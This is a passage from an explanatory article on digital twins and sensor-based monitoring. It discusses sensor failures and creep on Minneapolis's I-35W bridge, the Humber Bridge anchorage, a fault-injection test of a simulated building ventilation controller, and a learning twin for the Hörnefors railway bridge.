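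Brown and colleagues name five girder gauges that appear to have given erroneous readings in service. If those were the only later losses among the 134, about 96 per cent would survive a decade and, at a constant rate, 68 per cent would survive a century. But the rate may not stay constant, and a ten-year record is too short to show when gauges begin to wear out. The survival rate of gauges inside the concrete may later fall below 90 per cent a decade as moisture reaches their seals and cables, and nobody can take them out for repair. The researchers didn't replace any of the four failed thermistors, because a thermometer on the surface would not measure the temperature inside.

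A sensor that still works may also give misleading readings. The readings from the resistive strain gauges drifted for reasons unrelated to the bridge, and the researchers stopped recording them. Six thermistors above one wall of the girder seem to measure temperature properly, but nobody is certain exactly where they are. The contractor installed most gauges when no researcher was present, and some were set at the wrong angle or connected to the wrong channel. The installers also didn't record the temperature when they took the first strain readings, so the vibrating-wire gauges can show how strain has changed since 2008 but not the total strain in the concrete.

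### Four ways to lose a measurement

An engineer who sees something odd in a long record has to work out which of four failures caused it, because each needs a different repair.

| Failure | How it looks | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | One channel goes silent or gives impossible values | Other sensors on the same logger still work |
| Gap in the record | A whole group goes silent together | Power, logger and server records; data resume after a restart |
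| Drifting sensor | Plausible values move slowly away from those nearby | A second sensor, or a physical quantity that cannot have changed |
| Replacement that reads differently | The record jumps on the date of a repair | The maintenance log, and no jump elsewhere |

Gaps in the data were the most common problem. For the system that records the accelerometers and potentiometers, the review's appendix lists 29 problems between August 2009 and May 2018 and attributes 11 of them to lightning. The recording units were wired in series, so a failure in one cut off every unit beyond it. In September 2014, a storm took five of the eight units offline. Restarting one of them fixed the problem, but nobody did this until February 2015. The appendix lists 22 gaps for the fibre-optic system, 16 of them without a documented cause. Three others occurred because the database file had grown too large to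 accept more data.

Loggers with enough memory can prevent gaps in the data. When a power supply failed in October 2010, the loggers on both bridges lost their connection to the server but kept recording. The northbound logger had enough memory to hold everything until the repair in January. The southbound logger had the same memory but more sensors, so it overwrote more than five weeks of data.

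A drifting sensor is the most dangerous of the four for any system that makes decisions automatically, because its readings look normal. Comparing two sensors can reveal drift, though a third source is usually needed to tell which one is wrong. Each expansion joint has two potentiometers, one in each of the girder's two hollow boxes, and the neighbouring bridge provides a further comparison.

Physics can provide that third source. The accelerometers on this bridge also register gravity, which stays constant. Their gravity readings varied with the time of day and the season, so the researchers concluded that temperature was affecting the accelerometers themselves. Some accelerometers on one recording unit occasionally lost the gravity reading, which pointed to poor electrical grounding. Strain gauges can be checked in a similar way. When a girder bends, strain should vary almost in a straight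 line from top to bottom, so a gauge whose reading falls far from that line is suspect.

The hardest case on this bridge was a sensor replacement. In February 2013 the researchers replaced lightning-damaged potentiometers with eight new ones and moved some to new channels. The readings from the joint at the south end of the southbound bridge then jumped. No other sensor showed a large movement, so the researchers attributed the jump to the electronics. Changing the channel again in April removed most of the jump, but the readings remained about 5 millimetres from the expected values, a difference equal to about a sixth of all the slow movement measured at this joint in ten years.

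To use the record anyway, Brown and colleagues added a step to their fit at each of four repair dates and estimated its height from the data. Such a step can absorb real movement that happened during the gap, and they found that the steps made the corrected record follow whichever model of slow movement they had assumed. Records from the northbound bridge did not need these steps and showed similar movement.

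### Trucks of known weight

A load test compares the sensors' readings with a known load. French, Shield and colleagues (2012), in *Instrumentation, Monitoring, and Modeling of the I-35W Bridge*, describe two rounds of tests, one just before the bridge opened in September 2008 and one in October 2010. They parked eight sand trucks of about 23 tonnes each in marked positions, often side by side across the full width of the deck. They worked at night, when temperatures change less, and read the gauges with the deck empty before and after each set of tests. The difference between the loaded and empty readings is the strain due to the trucks.

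The two rounds gave nearly identical results in all but one arrangement, so neither the bridge nor most of its gauges had changed noticeably. *Instrumentation and Modeling of I-35W St. Anthony Falls Bridge* also reports that the finite element model agreed well with the measurements.

However, a load test cannot detect every kind of drift. Suppose a gauge's reading rises by 30 microstrain when the trucks arrive. Two years later, its reading for the empty bridge has drifted upward by 40 microstrain, but the trucks still add 30. The gauge passes the test because subtracting the empty reading removes the drift. The test would detect a gauge that had become less sensitive or a girder that had become less stiff, and neighbouring gauges could help distinguish the two.

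Such tests are also hard to repeat. They needed the eight drivers and several other people on the deck, and in 2010 the interstate had to close at night. The trucks had to stay still during each round of readings, which took at least three minutes on the southbound bridge. In 2010 a power supply failed partway through, and the team had to skip some of the planned arrangements.

### Where two kinds of strain gauge disagreed

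The vibrating-wire gauges measure strain over 17 centimetres of concrete, and the fibre-optic gauges average it over 4 metres. The two types agreed well on slow changes in strain. Over ten years, the vibrating-wire gauges near the middle of the river span recorded about 200 to 300 microstrain of shortening, and the fibre-optic gauges on that span recorded 220 to 310.

The vibrating-wire and fibre-optic gauges agreed less well on daily changes, mainly because they need different temperature corrections. To find the strain due to forces, engineers have to subtract the concrete's thermal expansion, which is 10.1 microstrain per degree Celsius on this bridge. A vibrating-wire gauge has its own thermometer, and its steel wire expands by 11.5 microstrain per degree, slightly more than the concrete, so the correction is only 1.4 microstrain per degree. The fibre-optic gauges need the full correction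 of 10.1, and the researchers had to take the temperature from thermistors elsewhere in the bridge. If that temperature is wrong by 5 °C, the error is about 50 microstrain, compared with 7 for a vibrating-wire gauge with the same temperature error. Brown and colleagues estimate the fibre-optic error at 20 to 50 microstrain and recommend a thermometer beside every such gauge.

In October 2010, with the trucks parked near a pier, the fibre-optic gauges around the middle of the river span measured much higher strains than the team expected, and the researchers never found the cause. The three readings behind each value were consistent, and the gauges showed no malfunction. The bridge responded to heating in the same way before and after the test, so the researchers did not think it was damaged.

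### The Humber Bridge: sensors that people could reach

Sensors outside the concrete are easier to maintain, but someone has to keep maintaining them. The Humber Bridge, a suspension bridge in England that opened in 1981, has its main cables anchored in chambers at each end. Fidler, Vardanega and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term monitoring of the Humber Bridge Hessle anchorage chamber*, describe a wireless system that a Cambridge team installed in one pair of chambers in July 2007. Its sensors measure temperature and humidity. Humidity should stay below 60 per cent to keep the cables from corroding. The team fixed the system's central receiver to the wall with Velcro and duct tape and planned to run the system for six months, but it ran for more than ten years.

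They logged 14 visits to change batteries between May 2008 and November 2017. A pair of AA batteries lasted six or seven months, so the team moved to large lithium cells, which lasted about a year or more. But the lithium cells give little warning before they run out, because they hold their voltage until the last week or two. During one visit the team missed two sensors. After November 2017 they stopped changing the batteries to see how long the system would last. Transmissions began to fall a year later, and only three sensors were still working when Fidler and colleagues wrote their paper.

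In 2013 the telephone connection was due to end and the receiver no longer got security updates, so the team built a new receiver from two small computers that can restart each other. They also replaced one sensor unit twice and retired a tilt sensor that had stopped working. The original research funding ended in 2009, and the team had to find money elsewhere to continue.

The system detected real problems. Humidity rose above 60 per cent in early 2010, when workers left a hatch open, and above 80 per cent during work on the dehumidifiers in the winter of 2017–18. But the system sent no automatic warnings, and the researchers learned the cause of the later rises only by asking the bridge's operator. An engineer who didn't know about the dehumidifier work might have suspected that the sensors were faulty.

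A humidity sensor is also easier to replace than a strain gauge, because an engineer can check the new one against a reference instrument before installing it. A new strain gauge starts from zero, so continuing the old record requires an assumption about how the strain changed in between.

### Creep and shrinkage

Even with perfect sensors and no damage, measurements of the Saint Anthony Falls Bridge would change for decades because its concrete creeps and shrinks. Creep is the continued deformation of concrete under a steady load, here mostly its own weight and the compression from the tendons. Shrinkage is the loss of volume as the concrete dries. Both shorten the girder, which slackens the tendons. French, Shield and Hedegaard (2014), in *Modeling and Monitoring the Long-Term Behavior of Post-Tensioned Concrete Bridges*, warn that corrosion of the steel could produce similar behaviour.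 A twin therefore has to predict normal creep and shrinkage well to recognise corrosion in these measurements.

The researchers first had to separate slow shortening from daily and seasonal expansion. They fitted the movement at each joint with an equation that is, in words:

movement = effect of average temperature + effect of the temperature difference through the girder's depth + modelled creep and shrinkage + constant + residual

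Subtracting the temperature effects left the slow deformation, which still varied with the seasons because creep and shrinkage almost stop in a Minnesota winter and speed up in summer. French and colleagues therefore replaced calendar time with an adjusted age, the time the concrete would have needed at a constant 20 °C to change by the same amount. One calendar year corresponds to about 250 adjusted days.

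They then compared the result with six published models of creep and shrinkage. After 10.5 years, the slow movement at the southern joint was 32 millimetres. The two closest models overall were the American ACI 209, which predicted 9 millimetres less, and the European 1990 CEB/FIP code, which predicted 15 millimetres more. ACI 209 matched the measurements well for the first year and a half, but it predicted that movement would nearly stop within three to five years, and the bridge kept shortening after that.

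In laboratory tests, a different model fit best. French and colleagues measured creep and shrinkage in concrete cylinders for more than three years, and the results most closely matched the 1978 CEB/FIP code, which the designers had used. On the bridge, the same code overestimated the movement by a factor of two during the first five years. The cylinders were 10 centimetres across and were kept at steady humidity, while parts of the girder are 1.5 metres thick and stand outdoors. Thick concrete dries more slowly, and the models differ in how they scale up results from small samples.

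The models also do not err in the same direction on every bridge. Four of the six overestimated the movement in Minneapolis. Rizzo and Enshaeian (2021), in *Challenges in Bridge Health Monitoring*, cite a study of the Koror-Babeldaob Bridge in Palau in which most models underestimated how far the bridge would sag. An owner therefore has to fit the model to the bridge itself. *Time-Dependent Monitoring and Modeling of I-35W St. Anthony Falls Bridge. II* (2017) proposes using Bayesian regression to update the finite element predictions, which amounts to recalibration. Brown and colleagues found that the six models' updated predictions converged as the data increased from one year to ten. But they also repeat the 2014 report's warning that, without prior knowledge, this method cannot distinguish deterioration from a poor estimate of creep.

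### Why temperature comes to dominate

The slow movement is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, so the bridge would shorten about as much between its 10th and 20th years as between its first and second. Measurements at the southern joint imply about 7 millimetres of movement for each doubling of age, which averages less than a millimetre a year in the second decade.

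Temperature effects do not fade in this way. The bridge's average temperature has ranged from −26.7 to 37.9 °C, enough to change the length of 100 metres of its concrete by about 65 millimetres. At the middle of the river span, strain often varies by about 100 microstrain in a day, a third to a half of the strain caused there by creep and shrinkage in ten years. On 20 April 2014, warming between early morning and mid-afternoon changed the girder's curvature there by nearly twice as much as the eight trucks had.

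As creep slows, a small error in the temperature correction can exceed a year of slow movement. The correction relies mainly on one cross-section, which contains 42 of the 48 thermistors. Brown and colleagues advise future projects to spread thermistors over more cross-sections, with fewer in each, because temperatures near the thick piers may be quite different. They repeated their analysis with four sensors on the northbound bridge instead of nine on the southbound one and found similar movements. That is reassuring for an owner who expects to lose some thermistors, but neither set measured the temperature near the piers.

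The university's software uses the corrected movement to raise alarms. One check looks for sudden changes, and another tracks the rate of movement over about two years. In July 2018 the second check detected abnormal movement at the south end of the southbound bridge, but a programming error stopped the warning email. After the code was fixed, the alarm stayed on from August 2018 until December 2019. The northbound bridge was moving in much the same way, so a single faulty potentiometer is an unlikely cause. It raised no alarm because its limits were wider. The total shortening was as expected, but more of it appeared at the north end and less at the south. Brown and colleagues suggest that both bridges may be slowly shifting south as a whole, or that the southern abutment may be moving. They also note that a gap in the data the previous winter may have distorted the calculated rate.

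French and colleagues tested the alarms by adding artificial faults to real records, including a drift of only 6 millimetres over two years. The software found the faults unless someone had replaced a sensor at about the same time. Thirteen of the bridge's 14 potentiometer replacements took place between September 2010 and July 2013, while the researchers were still learning how the bridge normally moves.

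## A building twin given faulty sensor data on purpose

In Minneapolis, researchers added artificial faults to real bridge records to see whether their software would find them. A missed fault does harm only if it leads someone to make a worse decision. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) tested for that harm on a simulated building where a computer uses sensor readings to control the ventilation. Because the building is simulated, its true state is always available for comparison.

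### Twenty zones and a controller with the true values

The simulation covers 20 zones, each a room or group of rooms, for 30 days in steps of 15 minutes. It follows carbon dioxide (CO2), which people breathe out and which builds up when an occupied room gets too little fresh air. With N people in a zone and a ventilation rate v, the concentration heads towards

C* = C_out + (e × N) ÷ (v × V)

where C_out is the outdoor concentration, e is the amount each person adds and V is the size of the zone. In each step the concentration moves 28 per cent of the way to this level, plus a little random variation. When a controller finds that a zone has reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm), it raises the ventilation by 80 per cent for the next step.

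A separate part of the program turns the true concentration C into a sensor reading:

reading = C + drift + noise

The drift is a random walk, the running total of small random changes that are as likely to be up as down. At the standard setting, the daily changes have a standard deviation of 6 ppm. If they are independent, the typical drift after 30 days is 6 × √30, or about 33 ppm. Saad Saoud multiplied the drift by up to eight, which raises the 30-day figure to about 260 ppm, and deleted up to 20 per cent of the readings at random.

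The reference controller, which Saad Saoud calls the oracle, applies the 1,000 ppm rule to the true concentration. The raw-sensor controller applies the same rule to the faulty readings and repeats its last action when a reading is missing. A third controller uses the median of the last three readings. A "fault-aware" version of it also rejects implausible jumps and uses the number of people in the zone when it has no usable reading. The fifth never raises the ventilation. Within each run, all five have the same occupants, weather and sensor errors, so any difference in the results comes from the controllers.

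Saad Saoud made 100 runs at the standard setting, 50 at each level of drift or missing data alone, and 30 for each of 16 combinations of the two. The main measure of decisions is the share of steps in which a controller acted differently from the reference. The outcomes are the share of time above 1,000 ppm, the energy used and a comfort score from 0 to 100. For the combined tests, Saad Saoud set thresholds for a material difference in advance: 10 per cent of decisions, 2 percentage points of time above 1,000 ppm, or 1 comfort point.

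### Different decisions, nearly the same air

| Sensor faults | Raw sensor: decisions that differ | Raw sensor: comfort points lost | Median of three: decisions that differ | Median of three: comfort points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drift, 0.8% missing | 2.59% | 0.001 | 6.31% | 0.107 |
| Standard drift, 20% missing | 3.89% | 0.034 | 6.88% | 0.177 |
| 4 × drift, 20% missing | 5.25% | 0.056 | 7.35% | 0.206 |
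| 8 × drift, 1% missing | 7.00% | 0.076 | 8.63% | 0.183 |

Strong drift changed the most decisions. Losing a fifth of the readings changed fewer, because the last action was usually still the right one 15 minutes later. The outcomes hardly changed in any of these tests. At eight times the standard drift, the raw-sensor controller used about 0.3 per cent more energy than the reference, and its time above 1,000 ppm differed by 0.2 percentage points. In the combined tests, none of the 48 combinations of controller and fault level reached any of the three limits.

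Smoothing the readings increased disagreement with the reference more than a fourfold increase in drift did. If three readings in a row are 940, 980 and 1,020 ppm, their median is 980, so the controller waits even though the air has already passed the limit. The rules for rejecting jumps made almost no difference because they apply only when a reading changes by more than 800 ppm at once, and drift is far slower.

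### Data error, decision error and harm

Suppose the true concentration is 1,600 ppm and the sensor reads 1,680. Despite the 80 ppm error, the decision is right because both values are high enough to require more ventilation. If the true concentration is 990 ppm and the sensor reads 1,010, an error of only 20 ppm changes the decision, but it does little harm. If the air was steady at 990 ppm and the outdoor level is 420 ppm, fifteen minutes of extra ventilation lowers the concentration to about 918 ppm and wastes some energy.

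Most of the wrong decisions in the test were probably of this kind. The reference raised the ventilation in 41.3 per cent of all steps. The controller that never raised it missed all of these interventions and lost 11 comfort points. Under the strongest drift, the raw-sensor controller missed interventions in 2.9 per cent of all steps. A proportional loss would have been about 0.8 points, but the actual loss was less than a tenth of that. Saad Saoud gives three main reasons: needless and missed interventions partly cancelled out, the air responds slowly, and many disagreements came when the concentration was near the limit.

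The time above 1,000 ppm is weaker evidence because it barely changes with any kind of control. It was 41.3 per cent with the reference controller and 48.2 per cent with no control, so more than a quarter of the benefit of control could be lost without exceeding the 2-point limit. It also counts a room at 1,100 ppm the same as one at 3,000 ppm.

A single bad reading can do much more harm if it makes a machine shut down. *Development and Integration of a Digital Twin Model* describes a hydroelectric plant in Turkey that stopped because of a faulty water-pressure sensor. The plant's twin calculated the correct pressure, and the operators could then restart production.

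How much harm a decision does also depends on what the owner values. Saad Saoud combined air quality, energy and discomfort into one score, using various weights. With equal weights, the median controller scored better than the raw-sensor controller, although it disagreed with the reference controller more often. When energy had the most weight, the controller that never raised the ventilation scored best among those without access to the true values. The reference controller has better data than the others but not a better rule, so a controller that agrees with it does not necessarily control the building well.

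### A twin that agrees with its own faulty sensor

The owner of a real building or bridge doesn't know the true values. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a check the owner can do, comparing the model's output with the system's own measurements. This check can fail when the measurements are wrong.

If a thermostat is set to 20 °C but its sensor reads 2 °C too high, the heating stops when the sensor reads 20 °C and the room stays at 18 °C. A twin that predicts 20 °C will match every reading but overestimate the room temperature by 2 °C all winter.

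Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, measured how well a controller's corrections can hide a sensor fault. They used a year of simulated data from a ventilation system with a supply air temperature sensor that was wrong by 2 or 4 °C. The controller adjusted the cooling valve until the sensor read normally again. A physics check on the mixing of outdoor and indoor air separated faulty days from healthy ones no better than guessing (AUC 0.33 to 0.53).

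The fault did change how the sensors varied together. Chahine and Noura trained a model to predict each temperature from the other sensors and the positions of valves and dampers, then looked for readings that departed from the prediction. The AUC was at least 0.9992 for every supply-air fault. At a fixed alarm threshold, the method detected the fault on 83 per cent of the days with a bias of +2 °C and raised no false alarms. It was less reliable at identifying the faulty sensor, and for both 2 °C faults it ranked a neighbouring sensor as the most likely source. The method also needs training data from a period when every sensor was healthy.

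Recalibrating a bridge's twin can hide a biased sensor by adjusting the model to match its readings, much as a thermostat can hide one by adjusting the room. The error can also spread to places without sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) found that correcting a twin of pedestrian traffic with each new reading reduced its average error by 7.4 per cent, but the same step allows one corrupted counter to distort the estimates for nearby streets.

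*Weather-Driven Agricultural Decision-Making Using Digital Twins Under Imperfect Conditions* (2025) gives the main argument for testing in simulation: faults in real weather stations occur unpredictably, and detecting them requires a reference known to be right. The study therefore added spikes, malfunctions, drift and bias to simulated readings.

However, a test can be too easy if the twin is given the structure's true properties. *SPECTRA* (2026) tested damage detection on simulated buildings, using a twin with the exact mass, damping and stiffness of the healthy structure. The paper calls the size of the resulting damage signals optimistic, since a twin in the field would have to estimate those values from data.

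### Why the building test may understate the harm

The sensor drift in Saad Saoud's test has no preferred direction. A sensor that always reads 100 ppm low would delay extra ventilation until the true concentration reached 1,100 ppm, and nearly all its errors would be missed interventions, with few needless ones to offset them. Saad Saoud did not test such a constant bias but calls it an important next experiment. Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues found that many new CO2 sensors in commercial buildings were wrong by more than 75 ppm, and that errors above 200 ppm were not unusual. None of the facility managers they asked reported calibrating the sensors since installation.

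Averages may also hide some of the harm. If each zone's sensor drifts separately, one room can be stuffy for weeks while another gets too much air, and the average over 20 zones will look normal.

The gaps were also short. With a fifth of the readings missing at random, the chance that any four in a row are missing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, so few gaps last an hour. By contrast, one storm at the Saint Anthony Falls Bridge knocked out five recording units for months.

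Effects were larger in other simulations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Simulation-Based Framework for Sensor Error Impact Analysis*, also studied ventilation controlled by CO2. Errors in the outdoor-airflow sensors mattered most, while errors in the sensors for airflow to individual zones hardly mattered. When several key sensors had ordinary errors at once, yearly energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation changed by up to 16.9 per cent, and the proportion of outdoor air by up to 94 per cent.

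*Sensor Incipient Fault Impacts on Building Energy Performance* (2023) reports 3,600 simulations of a two-storey research building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, using a model calibrated to the real building. The researchers drew sensor errors from distributions centred on zero, as Saad Saoud did, but the building's simulated energy use ranged from 3.3 per cent below normal to 18.1 per cent above it. The effects of such errors on energy use therefore need not average to zero.

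Chen, Huang and Vrabie (2018), in *A Simulation Based Approach to Impact Assessment of Physical Faults*, found that the harm in a large commercial building also varies with the season and the control rule. Saad Saoud's test covers one simple rule and one month. Over longer periods, unrepaired faults accumulate. Gunay, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Energy and comfort performance benefits of early detection*, simulated an office over 50 years, with faults appearing at random in 75 components. When faults were repaired only after occupants complained, energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation rose by 16 to 62 per cent, mostly in the first ten years. Finding faults within a month prevented almost all the harm.

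For a learned twin, the test's most important omission is recalibration. Saad Saoud's controllers act directly on the sensor readings, and no step fits a model to the faulty data, so the test does not show what happens when sensor drift affects a recalibration.

### What a bridge version would need

A bridge version could start from published simulated monitoring data. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (Marafini, Zini and colleagues, 2026) provides three years of hourly measurements on a simulated six-metre steel beam, along with the code that generates them. The data include changing temperature and load, sudden and gradual damage, and seven kinds of sensor fault. Users can switch each effect on or off and always know the beam's true condition. But the benchmark simulates only one measuring point, so it cannot be used to test comparisons between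 neighbouring sensors. It also applies sensor faults to the vibration data but not to the deflections, and it involves no decisions.

The test would also need a twin that engineers recalibrate on the faulty readings. The simulated bridge should include effects that the twin leaves out, such as frost or stiff bearings. Otherwise, the twin will have the same unfair advantage as in *SPECTRA*. The faults should include constant bias, gaps of several months and replacement sensors that read differently from the old ones.

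*Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* (2024) argues that engineers should design monitoring around the decisions it has to support. Each of Saad Saoud's runs contains 57,600 decisions, one per zone every 15 minutes, and each decision can correct the one before. A bridge owner who decides after an inspection every two years makes only 25 decisions in 50 years. One wrong decision in 25 is 4 per cent, which is within Saad Saoud's limit of 10 per cent, but that decision might keep a cracked bridge open.

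The test should count missed damage and needless closures separately, because one kind of error does not offset the other. Li and colleagues, who calculated warning thresholds for the Vänersborg Bridge, note that a late warning exposes the public to a possible collapse, while a needless one disrupts traffic and wastes maintenance resources. The test should also record how late each warning came.

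Measuring how often rare failures happen also takes many more runs. If one simulated bridge in 1,000 collapses because of a sensor fault, 100 runs will contain no collapse about nine times out of ten. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 20 per cent of its value takes about 25,000 simulated bridge lives, so the physics model would probably need a fast surrogate.

The controller in a bridge test is usually a person. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023), which discusses the collapsed Morandi Bridge in Italy, warns that without a formal procedure people can interpret the same reports and calculations to justify any outcome. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor substitute for an engineer's judgement. A better test would give practising engineers the twin's reports on simulated bridges, some based on faulty readings and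 some on the true state, and ask whether they would inspect, restrict or close each bridge. Several engineers would have to judge each true-state report, because they may disagree even with perfect data, and that disagreement should not be attributed to the sensors.

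## A simulated railway bridge whose twin learns how fast it deteriorates

Torzoni, Tezzele and colleagues (2023), in *A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures*, built a twin for a simulation of the Hörnefors railway bridge in northern Sweden. The twin recommends when to restrict traffic and when to repair the bridge, and it predicts deterioration at a fixed rate that the team chose in advance. Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making*, replaced the fixed rate with one that the twin learns from the bridge's history.

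The bridge is real, but both studies simulate its trains, sensors and damage. It is a concrete frame with a 15.7-metre span and a single track on ballast. Its deck and supporting walls form one continuous piece, which keeps out much of the moisture that damages other bridges.

### From a passing train to a diagnosis

When a simulated train crosses, ten virtual sensors record the bridge's movement 400 times a second for 1.5 seconds. A neural network classifies the recording as showing either no damage or damage in one of six regions. If it finds damage, a second network trained for that region estimates how much stiffness the region has lost. Simulated damage starts at a loss of 30 per cent, and a loss of 80 per cent represents collapse. The twin divides this range into six bands, most of them 10 percentage points wide. Six regions with six bands each, plus the undamaged state, make 37 possible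 states.

Nobody has recordings of the real bridge in all these states, so the team simulated them. They ran a simplified physics model 10,000 times with different train speeds, axle loads and damage, and trained the networks on the results. They tested the networks on 4,000 noisy recordings from the full physics model. The networks identified the right state 91.4 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, they usually mistook one band for a neighbouring one in the same region.

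The test results also provide a table of how often the networks return each diagnosis for each true state. The twin uses this table to decide how much weight a new diagnosis deserves:

new probability of a state ∝ probability of this diagnosis in that state × predicted probability of that state

Suppose the twin's forecast gives an 80 per cent chance that the damage is in the 45–55 band and a 20 per cent chance that it has reached 55–65. The networks then diagnose 55–65. Suppose also that they return this diagnosis 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 5 per cent of the time when the damage is in the lower band. Multiplying each band's forecast probability by the chance of this diagnosis gives 0.18 for the higher band and 0.04 for the lower, so the probability of the higher band rises to 82 per cent. If the forecast had given the higher band only a 5 per cent chance, the same diagnosis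 would have raised it to just under 50 per cent, and the twin would have needed another train to change its estimate. This reliance on the forecast is one reason the 2023 twin sometimes lagged behind the simulated damage by up to two steps.

The forecast comes from a transition model, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. In 2023, Torzoni and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance per step that damage would move up one band under normal traffic, and a 3 per cent chance if only light trains were allowed.

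Both figures were too low for the simulated bridge. Its stiffness loss grew by about 1.5 percentage points per step under normal traffic and 0.95 under restrictions. Because each band was 10 points wide, the chance of moving up a band at each step was roughly 15 per cent under normal traffic and 9.5 per cent under restrictions. The team noticed that one of the twin's forecasts underestimated the rate of deterioration, and proposed learning the transition model from data.

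### Choosing between traffic, restrictions and repair

The twin chooses its recommendation by a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compute one, the team gave each action a number of points:

| Action | Effect in the simulation | Points, 2023 | Points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Normal traffic; damage may grow | +30 | +30 |
| Restrict traffic | Trains under 18 tonnes per axle; damage grows more slowly | +27 | +18 |
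| Minor repair | Damage shrinks | Not available | −75 |
| Perfect repair | Damage disappears | −250 | −250 |

All four act on the bridge or its traffic, and none recalibrates the twin.

Each step also carries a damage penalty of e^(5δ) − 4 points, where δ is the fraction of stiffness lost. The penalty is about 8 points at a loss of 50 per cent. At 70 per cent it is about 29, which cancels nearly all the points earned from normal traffic. At about 80 per cent it jumps to 250.

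The best action is not always the one that earns most in the next step, because normal traffic today may lead to an expensive repair later. The calculation therefore gives each state a value V, the total number of points the owner can expect from that state onwards:

V(state now) = the highest, over all actions, of [points now + expected V(next state)]

The 2023 version planned over an unlimited time horizon, with each step weighted 10 per cent less than the one before. Its policy allowed normal traffic up to a loss of 35 per cent, restricted traffic between 35 and 65 per cent, and called for a perfect repair above 65 per cent.

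Varetti and colleagues plan instead for a fixed life of 60 steps. Their method starts at the last step, which has no later steps to consider, and works backwards. Near the end of the bridge's life, the twin is less likely to recommend a perfect repair, because too few steps remain to recover its cost. This makes sense only if the bridge closes on time. The authorities at Worms dropped their plan to demolish the Nibelungen Bridge, and an owner who had followed such a policy there would have let the bridge deteriorate just before deciding to keep it.

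### Learning the rate by counting

In the simplest version of the learning method, a bridge either stays in its damage band at each step or moves up by one. The engineer begins with a guess, expressed as imaginary past observations called prior counts. Prior counts of 18 steps without worsening and 2 with it give an estimated rate of

2 ÷ (18 + 2) = 0.10

Over the next ten steps, the bridge worsens three times. The twin adds these to the counts:

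(2 + 3) ÷ (20 + 10) = 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17

The ten new steps alone would have given an estimate of 0.30, but the prior counts keep it lower. An engineer who was more confident in the first guess could have started with 20 worsenings in 200 steps. The same ten steps would then have raised the estimate only to 0.11.

The counts also define a probability distribution for the rate, called a beta distribution. If a and b are the prior counts with and without worsening, and N₁ and N₀ are the new ones, the update is

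Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + N₁, b + N₀)

The distribution narrows as the counts grow. Updating it requires no retraining and almost no computing time, so the twin can do so after every step.

A change in the deterioration rate from 0.10 to 0.17 can alter a decision. Suppose the damage is so severe that one more worsening would bring the 250-point penalty. At a rate of 0.10, the expected penalty is 25 points. Normal traffic earns 30 points per step, so keeping the line open is still better than closing it for a step and earning nothing. At 0.17, the expected penalty is about 42 points, and closing the line is better. The full calculation also includes the points lost to existing damage and what may happen later.

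In their experiments, Varetti and colleagues let the bridge stay in its band or move one or two bands in a step. They keep separate counts for normal traffic, restricted traffic and minor repairs, and assume that a perfect repair always works. After each update, the twin recomputes its whole policy from the most probable rates, which differ slightly from the averages above.

The counts are pooled across all regions and damage levels, so a step from light to moderate damage also changes the predicted rate of deterioration at severe damage. Separate counts for each combination of 37 states and four actions would need 148 sets, and a history of 60 steps would leave most of them empty. Varetti and colleagues consider pooling appropriate when the action matters more than the current damage, or when data are scarce. If damage accelerates as it grows, as it may once cracks let water into concrete,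 a pooled rate would be too high for a sound bridge and too low for a badly damaged one.

### What the learning gained

Varetti and colleagues ran 100 simulated histories of 60 steps with the learning twin and 100 with a twin whose transition model stayed at the initial guess. The learning twin scored 17 per cent more points on average. The bridge never reached the state representing collapse with either twin.

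The learning twin identified the bridge's current state with 93.6 per cent accuracy, barely better than the fixed twin's 93.15 per cent. An estimate counts as right if it is within 10 percentage points of the true stiffness loss, and the measure excludes times when the bridge was undamaged. The similar accuracy is unsurprising because both twins use the same diagnostic networks, and the learning twin's gain came from better planning.

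It may not have come mainly from learning how fast the bridge deteriorates, because the initial guesses about deterioration were already close to the rates in the simulation. The prior counts and the simulation's settings imply these probabilities for a single step:

| Action | Change | Initial guess | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 48% | 45% |
| | One band worse | 33% | 36% |
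| | Two bands worse | 19% | 18% |
| Restrict traffic | None | 59% | 60% |
| | One band worse | 29% | 30% |
| | Two bands worse | 12% | 10% |
| Minor repair | None | 14% | 0% |
| | One band better | 45% | 25% |
| | Two bands better | 41% | 75% |

The simulation also adds about 2 percentage points to every loss or recovery of stiffness, so the bridge deteriorated, and recovered after repairs, somewhat more than the last column implies. Even allowing for this, the guess about minor repairs was the furthest off. Some of the 17 per cent probably came from discovering that these cheap repairs work better than expected, but Varetti and colleagues don't report how much each learned rate contributed.

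The results also depend on the choice of points. A step in the collapsed state is penalised 250 points, no more than a perfect repair. For a real railway bridge, a collapse would cost far more than a repair. A policy computed with realistic costs would probably call for earlier repairs, and the benefit of learning might be larger or smaller. The team describes the points as indicative and suggests taking real values from the price lists of public agencies and companies.

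They also warn that a fixed model can let the bridge collapse if its initial rates are far from the true ones. This is plausible, but the bridge did not collapse in any of the 100 histories with the fixed twin, so the reported benefit is economic.

The simulated bridge also deteriorates very quickly. Under normal traffic, a damaged region loses about 9 percentage points of stiffness per step, so it would go from first damage to collapse in five or six steps, compared with more than 30 in the 2023 version. The team chose the process to demonstrate the twin's abilities, and rapid deterioration makes the counts build up quickly. If a real bridge moved up one band every 20 years, a century of monitoring would record about five such moves. An owner who updated the counts once a year, starting from 2 worsenings in 20, would expect 3 in 40 after two decades. The estimated rate would then be 0.075,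 still 50% above the true rate of 0.05.

### False counts from a drifting sensor

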